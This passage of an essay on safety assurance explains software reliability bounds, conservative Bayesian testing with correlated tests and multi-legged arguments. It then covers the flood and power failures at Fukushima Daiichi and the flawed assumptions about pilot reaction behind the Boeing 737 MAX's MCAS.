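The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand. A perfect backup never fails, so this requires the software to fail and the backup to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect backup, which is that it fails whenever the software does. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. A hard demand can make the software fail, but it can't change that fact. So if the assessor knows both probabilities, the two events are independent and the bound is their product:

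P(both fail) ≤ P(software fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If the software fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The assessor needs only 99% confidence that the backup is perfect to improve the bound a hundredfold. A proof that the backup matches its specification is a reason to lower the probability of imperfection, but not to zero, because the specification may be wrong.

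In practice the assessor has only beliefs about the two probabilities, and one worry can affect both. Someone who sees the software fail in testing may wonder whether its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If the backup's designers worked from the same requirements, the backup becomes suspect too.

As an invented example, suppose there is a one in 100 chance that both teams worked from a mistaken requirement. If they did, the software fails on one demand in 20 and the backup has a one in two chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the software fails on one demand in 2,000 and the backup has a one in 200 chance of being imperfect. On average, the software still fails on about one demand in 1,000 and the backup still has about a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, so multiplying the averages gives one in 100,000 as before. But multiplying within each case and then averaging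 gives about one in 4,000, which is 25 times worse, and almost all of that comes from the case where the requirement is mistaken.

Littlewood and Rushby account for shared doubts by setting aside a probability C that a common fault defeats both systems, and treating failure as certain in that case. The bound becomes roughly C plus the product of the software's failure probability and the backup's probability of imperfection. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, the lowest figure that British nuclear practice recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With the earlier figures, the total is about two in 100,000. Better systems then improve it very little. If both probabilities were one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. That value of C is reasonable only if the assessor is very sure that both teams understood the requirements.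 In the invented example, C would have to be one in 100.

The assessments of Sizewell B reached a similar limit. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that common-cause failures, not random ones, limited the reliability claimed for the two systems.

Littlewood and Rushby also describe an aircraft incident in which a mistaken requirement defeated a separate monitor. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. The computer in use was producing correct commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the warning computer discarded that warning unless both control computers had failed.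 The device was independent of the faulty computer, but its warning depended on the same mistaken test of whether a computer was healthy. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Povyakalo propose another way to handle shared doubts, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the backup's chance of being imperfect is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million. This holds however the two doubts are related. But a 15% doubt remains, and putting it into the bound x + y − xy guarantees a failure probability no better than 15%.

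### The worst beliefs that fit the evidence

Testing can reduce the doubt, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to calculate by how much. Before testing, the assessor states how likely each possible failure probability is. This is the prior, which the assessor then updates on the test results. But nobody has evidence for a complete prior. Statisticians often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds beliefs the assessor never held. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that this does little harm when there are plenty of data, but when tests reveal few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the added beliefs.

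Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. In an example of the method from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor wants to claim that some software fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

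1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. Here that is 75% confidence, before testing, that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands.
2. The assessor considers every prior that fits this statement. The 75% can lie anywhere from zero to one in 100,000, and the other 25% anywhere above that.
3. From these, the assessor takes the prior that gives the claim the least support after testing. It puts the whole 75% at exactly one in 100,000 and the whole 25% just above one in 10,000. The good software is then as bad as the stated belief allows, and the bad software only just misses the requirement, which makes it as hard as possible to detect.
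4. The assessor updates this prior on the tests. The good software has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without failure, and the bad software has a 37% chance. Confidence in the claim therefore rises from 75% to (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.37), or 88%.

After 50,000 tests without a failure, it reaches 99.6%. No prior that fits the stated belief gives a lower figure, though the assessor's real beliefs may well justify a higher one.

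The worst prior depends on the claim. The one above is worst for the claim that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, but a different prior is worst for the claim that the next 1,000 demands will go well. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who try to be cautious without finding the worst prior for their claim can end up too optimistic.

Until recently, researchers had mostly worked out exact formulas for the worst prior one special case at a time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) gives a general solution for one common question, how likely the software is to handle a given number of future demands without failing. The solution works for any number of past failures, and the assessor can divide the possible failure probabilities into as many ranges as the evidence supports.

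They compare it with a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure before the assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. A cautious assessor might keep only the prior's probabilities that the failure probability is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. This assessor needs 46,861 demands without failure to reach the same conclusion. The difference of more than 40,000 demands comes from unstated details of the even prior, even though that prior seems to express ignorance.

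Vague beliefs can also make testing useless once the software has failed. If the assessor has divided the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges, the lower one starting at zero, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. This happens because, in the worst case, the lower range contains only perfect software, which the failure has ruled out, and the upper range contains only software that almost always fails. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence, before testing, that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect.

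### When the tests may all be easy

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, meaning that for a given failure probability, the chance of passing one test does not depend on the results of the others. This assumption can be false. The test inputs may all happen to be easy, or the procedure that generates them may never produce the kind that causes failures. The oracle, the program or person that decides whether each response was correct, may miss failures. In any of these cases, poor software is likely to pass many tests in a row.

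Salako and Zhao add this doubt to conservative Bayesian inference. Besides beliefs about the software, the assessor states a probability that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that passes tend to follow passes and failures to follow failures. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the correlation is perfect and every test has the same result as the first. Software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then has about a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests, the same as its chance of passing one.

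With this doubt included, too many successes can reduce confidence. Suppose the assessor who was 75% confident of one failure in 100,000 demands also gives a 5% probability to the tests being correlated. Confidence that the software meets one in 10,000 then rises to about 90% after 40,000 tests without failure, but falls to about 9% after 500,000. Even software that fails once in 100,000 demands would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests, so the perfect record begins to suggest that the tests can't detect failures.

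The fall occurs partly because the method is cautious. The worst prior gives all the good software a failure probability of exactly one in 100,000, although a real assessor would allow that it might be much better and that the record might be genuine. Salako and Zhao show that the fall disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the software has no faults, since faultless software passes any number of tests.

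Their example is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. Confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands now never falls as successful tests accumulate, but it can't rise above a ceiling:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9999 × φ)

Here φ is the assessor's probability, before testing, that the tests are correlated. If φ is 5%, confidence never exceeds about 93%, and if φ is 1%, it never exceeds 98.6%. To reach 99%, the assessor must start with φ below about 0.7%. More tests of the same kind can't raise these limits, because faultless software and perfectly correlated tests both produce an unbroken run of passes. The assessor needs evidence about the tests themselves, for example that the oracle recognises a wrong response.

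Even below that ceiling, a small doubt can greatly weaken the conclusion. In another of their examples, software that may have faults has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are certain to be independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the software fails less than about once in 21,000 demands. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability that the tests are correlated, they can be 99% confident only that it fails less than once in ten demands.

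A few failures can help an assessor gain confidence, because they show that the tests can reveal failures. Salako and Zhao find that for self-driving cars, where some failures are inevitable, confidence can approach certainty after enough further driving if the assessor started with strong enough beliefs. Nuclear assessors don't normally get this reassurance, because they require a run of tests without failure. If a failure occurs, the engineers fix the software and restart the tests.

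### A second argument for the same claim

If one argument leaves too much doubt, the assessor can add another that relies on different evidence. A British defence standard, for example, suggested supporting a claim about software with both a logical proof and statistical tests. Engineers call each argument a leg, and hope that if one leg fails, the other will still support the claim.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the combination of testing and proof for a protection system that has passed both. The tests are misleading if the oracle is wrong, and the proof is misleading if the specification is wrong. These doubts are probably related, since whoever builds the oracle may use the specification to decide which responses are correct. Two legs of the argument that each give 90% confidence therefore can't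 be assumed to give 99% together. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof reduced the doubt left by the tests by two thirds. But Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a completely successful second leg reduced confidence in the claim.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Of 2,000 systems, 1,800 are safe and 200 are not. The specification is wrong for 5% of each group, which is 90 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones. The oracle relies on the specification, so the tests catch every unsafe system except those 10. Of the 1,810 systems that pass their tests, 10 are unsafe, or about 0.55%.

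The engineers now try to prove that each of these systems meets its specification. Suppose the wrong specifications are too lax, so all 100 systems that have one pass easily. If every safe system with a correct specification also passes, no system is ruled out and the doubt stays at 0.55%. But real proofs are hard, and the engineers may complete them for only half of the safe systems with correct specifications. That leaves 855 of those systems, plus the 90 safe and 10 unsafe systems with wrong specifications. Now 10 of the 955 remaining systems are unsafe, or 1.05%. A successful proof has almost doubled the doubt, because it is easier to prove that a system meets a lax specification.

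Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. Their result suggests that assessors should look for what two arguments have in common before giving credit for both. In the invented case, an oracle written without using the specification would probably have caught most of the 10 unsafe systems.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Some engineers would rather not attach probabilities to software at all. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the probability of a software failure describes uncertainty about which circumstances will cause one and when they will arise. They are answering an old objection that it makes no sense to speak of software's reliability because software fails systematically, meaning that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur.

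The numbers that express an assessor's confidence are harder to defend. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience in estimating the probability that a system is imperfect, so they have little idea what values assessors would choose. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen published methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible answer, rather than with experiments or historical evidence. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

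The bound x + y − xy is a theorem, so it holds if the doubt x is right. But x comes from an expert's judgement, and nobody has checked whether experts who express 99.91% confidence are wrong only nine times in 10,000. Checking would require the operating records of thousands of assessed systems.

The numbers can still be useful for rejecting claims. Strigini (2025) argues that writing out the probabilities can reveal that a claim is untenable, and that a more modest claim might be provable with evidence nobody had thought to collect. In the 1980s, for example, Littlewood began asking how Airbus could support its sales talk of a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Rejecting a claim this way doesn't require an accurate estimate of anyone's confidence. If a claim needs 99.999% confidence in a single argument about complex software, we can reject it because nobody could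 justify that much confidence.

Not all supporters of quantifying confidence want to rely on numbers alone. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat probability as one of four ways to judge a safety case, along with its logic, its response to challenges and its remaining risks. Their broader aim is to remove doubts instead of adding them up. In December 2025 they nevertheless published *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which presents a new way to calculate confidence that they call "simple, systematic and sound".

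Cautious figures also cause trouble when engineers combine them with best estimates. A risk model of a whole power station mostly uses best estimates for its pumps, valves and power supplies. If the figure for software is a worst case, software can appear to dominate the risk even when it doesn't, and the operator may spend money on it that would have prevented more accidents elsewhere. A station may therefore need two figures for the same software, a cautious one for deciding whether the shutdown system is acceptable and a best estimate for comparing software failure with the station's other risks. However, a research report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found that engineers lacked guidance on how to produce best estimates for software.

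## Fukushima and protection that does not depend on the forecast

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant first decide on the worst conditions its safety systems must withstand, such as the strongest earthquake and the highest flood. These conditions are the plant's design basis. The safety argument then shows that the plant can survive them without releasing dangerous amounts of radioactivity. This guarantee is conditional because it does not cover anything worse than the design basis, which engineers call a beyond-design-basis event.

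The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had seawalls built for a tsunami of 5.5 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave 14 to 15 metres high over them. The fuel in three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), partly blames a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable. IAEA reviewers who visited in 2007 found that Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than those a plant was designed to withstand, because officials considered the plants safe enough already.

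### Forecasts of the wave

The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), revised its estimate of the highest tsunami several times. The heights below are in metres above a local reference sea level. The cooling pumps stood on ground at 4 metres, and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres.

| Year | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at a port 50 km away |
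| 2002 | 5.7 | Simulations of earthquakes like those in Japan's historical records |
| 2008 | 9.3 at the pumps, 15.7 at the site's southern end | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2009 | 6.1 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data |
| 2011 | 14–15 | The actual wave |

A technical volume also titled *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* explains why most of the estimates were so low. The historical records covered only a few hundred years, while the events that matter for a nuclear plant may occur once in 10,000 years. The records showed no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench opposite the plant, and the engineers assumed that none would happen there. The 2002 estimate came from 145 simulations that used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. All of them left out that part of the trench, so running more would not have revealed the mistake.

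TEPCO dropped the assumption in a trial calculation in 2008. A government research body had proposed that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, so TEPCO's engineers modelled an 1896 earthquake, which had occurred more than 100 kilometres to the north, as if it had struck off Fukushima. The resulting wave would have flooded the main buildings. TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineers' society to review whether such an earthquake was a reasonable assumption, and the review was still under way in March 2011. Meanwhile, TEPCO added no protection against the larger wave, and the regulator did not insist on any.

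Japan's parliament appointed its own investigators, who were harsher. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO cited the low probability of a large tsunami as a reason not to act, but it also postponed action by arguing that methods for calculating such probabilities were too uncertain to use in a safety assessment.

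One trial calculation from 2006 put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. Even at the higher rate, the chance of one occurring in 40 years of operation was only about one in 2,500. An error in the calculation is a more likely explanation for such a flood than bad luck.

The Onagawa plant, 120 kilometres to the north, had an equally poor forecast. In 1970 its engineers expected a tsunami of only 2 or 3 metres, but its main buildings stood on ground 14.8 metres above the sea. That height protected the plant in 2011, and its reactors shut down safely.

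### How one wave disabled the backups

A reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, and its cooling systems need electricity to run or to be controlled. Fukushima Daiichi had outside power lines, 13 emergency diesel generators and banks of batteries. The earthquake cut the outside lines, and the generators started automatically, as designed.

About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the largest wave flooded the seawater pumps on the shore that cooled most of the diesels. Water also poured into the buildings and damaged generators and the switchgear that distributes their power. Three diesels were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. All three seem to have survived the flood, but the water ruined the basement switchgear that carried power from two of them. Only the air-cooled diesel at Unit 6, on higher ground, continued to supply power.

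If the 13 generators had failed independently, each with a 1-in-20 chance, the probability of losing exactly 12 would have been about three in a quadrillion. The generators used different cooling methods, but this did not help when the equipment they supplied power to was in the same flooded basement.

The batteries could have run essential instruments and controls for about eight hours, but the batteries in Units 1, 2 and 4 failed within 15 minutes of the flood. Operators in the control room for Units 1 and 2 could no longer see the water level in the reactors. The fuel in Unit 1 was damaged within about five hours. Unit 3 still had battery power, and its fuel began to melt after about 43 hours. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump designed to run for at least four hours kept running without electricity for about 68 hours, and melting began after about 76. Workers saved Units 5 and 6 with the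 one surviving diesel generator, because a cable installed years earlier connected the two units, but there was no such cable to Units 1 to 4.

TEPCO had a warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour and some of it entered the room that housed the emergency power system. The company's later risk studies still left out flooding.

The parliamentary commission doubted that the wave caused all the power failures. TEPCO had used arrival times from a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore. The wave reached the plant later than that, so at least one generator at Unit 1 might have stopped before the water arrived. The IAEA later concluded that the tsunami was responsible, because records showed that the generators stopped immediately after the seawater pumps did. The IAEA's account is better supported, though it relies on TEPCO's analysis.

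### Cliff edges

The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design basis, but it did much less damage. At Unit 2 the strongest horizontal shaking was 26% above the value engineers had calculated in a 2008 reassessment, but inspectors found no sign of significant damage to safety equipment. Engineers had made the structures considerably stronger than the expected earthquake required.

Floods are different because they have what engineers call a cliff edge, a point at which a slightly worse event does far more harm. A wave that stops 10 centimetres below the top of a wall does no damage behind it, but one that rises slightly above the wall may send enough water into a basement to disable every power supply there. A higher wall makes this less likely but does not reduce the harm once water comes over the top.

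Suppose two plants have identical seawalls, and a wave comes over each wall once in 1,000 years on average. The first plant keeps all its electrical equipment in the basement, so its reactor melts down in every flood. The second has watertight doors, a generator on a hill and crews who have practised with portable pumps, so its reactor melts down in one of every 50 floods. The yearly chance of a meltdown is therefore one in 1,000 at the first plant and one in 50,000 at the second.

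Suppose the forecast was wrong and waves come over the walls once in 100 years. The chance of disaster rises to one in 100 at the first plant and one in 5,000 at the second. Even if the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, the second plant is five times safer than the first would be with a correct forecast. Its extra protection reduces the probability of disaster given that the assumption has failed, which is part of the second term in the formula from the collider debate.

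### Planning for the loss of power

After Fukushima, regulators began to require more of this kind of protection. On 12 March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every US reactor operator to plan for losing all alternating-current power and the normal source of cooling water at the same time, at every reactor on a site (*Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses with Regard to Requirements for Mitigation*, 2012). The industry responded with FLEX, a set of strategies that use portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables to supply water and power in several ways.

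According to Nuclear Engineering International, the order divides the response into three phases. Operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable equipment kept at the site, and finally bring in enough help from elsewhere to keep the fuel cool indefinitely. The plan starts from the condition of the plant, so the crew can follow it whether a tsunami, a storm or some unforeseen event cut the power. The NRC made the requirements a general regulation in *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019).

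After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. The parliamentary commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed those measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

European regulators responded with "stress tests" in 2011 and 2012. Operators had to work out how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before the plant's safety deteriorated sharply. They also had to assume that the plant lost its power supplies and cooling systems one after another, however unlikely that seemed, and calculate how long they would have before the fuel was damaged. An operator who learns that the batteries last only two hours has a reason to install larger ones without first settling how high a tsunami could be. The tests showed operators and regulators where to add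 protection, but did not make any plant safer by themselves.

The IAEA's standard for reactor design, SSR-2/1, now requires designers to plan for "design extension conditions", which are accidents worse than the design basis, including some in which the core melts. Designers may use realistic assumptions instead of the most pessimistic ones, but they must keep any release of radioactivity within acceptable limits. For example, they may have to show that the containment building would hold if the core melted, even though other systems exist to prevent melting. This makes the public's safety less dependent on the forecast, but someone still has to choose which accidents to include and may leave some out.

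### Calculated risks and the accident record

Operators also estimate how often a reactor's fuel will suffer serious damage. For Japanese pressurised water reactors that have restarted since 2011, the estimates generally fall between one in a million and one in 100,000 for each year a reactor runs. Critics compare such estimates with the historical record, which by one count includes eight core-damage accidents worldwide in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900. At a rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.15, and the chance of eight or more less than one in 100 billion.

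That calculation treats the accidents as independent, but the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause. People also disagree about which accidents to count, and some lists include small early reactors. A much more lenient count would include only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each. On that count, the chance of three or more accidents would still be about one in 2,000 if the true rate were one in 100,000, and about 19% if it were one in 10,000. The record is therefore strong evidence that past reactors had an average accident rate above one in 100,000, but on the lenient count it is compatible with one in 10,000.

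Defenders of the calculations reply that an average over past reactors is weak evidence about a particular plant today. Chernobyl had no containment vessel, for instance, and operators elsewhere made changes after each major accident. Engineers also can't use an average to decide which pump or valve to improve. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, considered whether the accident record makes risk calculations unnecessary, and described the calculations as an important decision-making tool. Some analysts also study near misses, which are more common than meltdowns and so provide more data.

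The two sides are partly answering different questions. Engineers can use a risk calculation to compare the hazards it includes, even if its total is too low. But TEPCO's risk studies left out flooding, so engineers could not use them to estimate the plant's total risk or to see that the basement switchgear was one of its worst weaknesses. The historical record includes accidents that nobody thought to model, so it is a useful check on the calculated total.

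### Where fallback protection runs out

Portable equipment costs money to buy, store and maintain, and crews must practise with it. Japanese operators lobbied against stricter rules for severe accidents, partly to avoid modifications that would interrupt reactor operations. Deciding how much to spend on protection also still depends on a forecast of how often floods will come over the wall. Suppose a meltdown would cost $100 billion. The extra protection at the second invented plant prevents 49 out of 50 meltdowns. If floods come over the wall once in 1,000 years, it prevents an average of $98 million in damage a year. If they come once in a million years, it prevents only $98,000 a year. FLEX is easier to justify than protection against floods alone, because the same equipment is useful after many kinds of accident.

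A fallback can also share the weakness of the system it is meant to replace. The NRC notes that newer methods have sometimes produced flood levels higher than those a plant was licensed for. American operators were reassessing their flood hazards while planning their FLEX strategies. If an operator used the old flood level to decide where to store a portable generator, one flood could ruin both the generator and the installed equipment.

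The IAEA's account of the emergency at Fukushima shows how difficult portable equipment can be to use. The first power-supply vehicle arrived more than six hours after the blackout, by which time the fuel in Unit 1 was damaged. Workers finished connecting a mobile supply the next afternoon, but within minutes a hydrogen explosion damaged it, along with the hoses for injecting seawater. Fire engines could pump water into the reactor only if its pressure was below 8 bar. On the first evening the pressure was close to 70 bar, and the valves that could have lowered it needed electricity and compressed air. Planning the connections in advance should avoid some of these delays, but a portable pump is of little use unless the crew can also lower the reactor's pressure.

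For some failures, no fallback would work. If the thick steel vessel around a reactor core burst, pumps might be unable to keep the fuel covered with water, and the rupture could also damage the containment. Engineers therefore rely on careful manufacture and repeated inspection to make such a rupture extremely unlikely. The safety argument depends on their being right about the steel, just as a collider's safety argument depends on physicists being right that it cannot trigger vacuum decay.

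## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumptions about pilots

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that if a sensor was faulty, the pilots would notice the problem and correct it within seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the airliner in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots did not react as the analysis had assumed.

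### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added MCAS to counter the engines' tendency to pitch the nose up.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed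 high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors are exposed and easily damaged. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds hit sensors on US aircraft. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

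### Why one sensor seemed enough

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a more severe rating requires more protection. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning the movement might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The House committee notes that this rating did not require a second sensor. A catastrophic rating would have made a single sensor very hard to defend, because the FAA's general principle is that no single failure should cause a catastrophe.

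The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, the trim wheel turning or the control column getting heavier, and would pull back on it or use the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure that includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The House committee reports that FAA guidance allowed four seconds for this. It also quotes an international review that gives the guideline for reaction time as three seconds and found no studies supporting the guidance.

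Boeing was therefore arguing that the fault was mild because pilots would correct it, and that one sensor was enough because the fault was mild. Any doubt that pilots would correct the fault also weakened the case for relying on one sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But a false angle-of-attack reading that activates MCAS also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests left out these warnings, so they didn't establish whether pilots could identify a moving stabiliser while several other alarms were going off.

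Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. After the first crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the function and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". Many systems on an airliner depend on trained pilots in this way, but Boeing had no good evidence that pilots would recognise this particular fault in time.

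### A stronger system with the same rating

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly when close to stalling at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

Accounts differ on how far Boeing rechecked its safety analysis. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and that the hazard rating stayed the same. The House committee cites a December 2018 presentation in which Boeing acknowledged that engineers had analyzed single and multiple failures before the change and had not redone the analysis. The hazard table still described the old limits. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the safety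 assessments were not consistently updated and that nobody had adequately reviewed the design assumptions.

These accounts are compatible because Boeing did recheck the rating, but its tests left out the other alarms. Repeating those tests could not show whether pilots would recognise the fault. TEPCO's 145 tsunami simulations had a similar weakness, because they all left out the same part of the trench.

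In December 2015, one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was needed, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting to the fault and MCAS was "small in comparison". They treated these alarms as a reason not to worry about MCAS, although the alarms would make it harder for pilots to notice what MCAS was doing.

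Nobody senior seems to have been responsible for the assumption as a whole. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### The pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing had a warning in November 2012. Two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a wind-up turn, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. One reacted in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because it was no longer possible to stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise it quickly enough.

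Boeing kept the lower rating of "hazardous" for that manoeuvre, reasoning that pilots would be trained to recognise the runaway and would work together. It recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA. Boeing was also removing information that might have helped pilots. On the day in March 2016 that its managers approved the stronger MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the stronger version.

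One slow reaction in an unusual manoeuvre is poor evidence of how often airline pilots would fail. But it cast doubt on the claim that pilots would react in time, and Boeing could have resolved that doubt by testing more crews with all the alarms active.

Pilots first faced these conditions in real flights rather than in tests. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same false reading. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the column. The flight data suggest that they later turned the electric trim back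 on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions.

### The forecast of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals. On 3 December, its staff estimated the risk of letting the MAX continue to fly. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly and expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. They forecast that, even with the new instructions, MCAS would cause more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life unless Boeing fixed it. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

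The House committee describes this as a forecast of one fatal crash every two years. That rate is an average for the future fleet. The fleet at the time had fewer than 400 aircraft, so the risk before July 2019 was lower, though still considerable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the forecast would amount to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 390 flying from early December until July would accumulate roughly 240 aircraft-years, giving about a one in 40 chance of a crash before the fix.

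That figure depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash before July would be about 20%, and if half failed, it would be about 70%.

The evidence available by December 2018 already suggested that one in 100 was too low. Investigators knew of two flights on which a false reading had activated MCAS. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. If only one activation in 100 led to a crash, the chance of at least one crash in two activations would be about 2%. Crews may have recovered from other activations that nobody reported, which would make the FAA's assumption more plausible. But that assumption implied about 99 recoveries for every crash, so the lack of reports was a reason to look for unreported recoveries.

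FAA officials defended the decision by saying that cockpit design always relies on pilots and that a redesign was under way. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, acknowledged that the instructions to pilots were only an interim measure. In February 2019, Bahrami and other officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". That month, an FAA draft review of MCAS found that Boeing had broken no rules.

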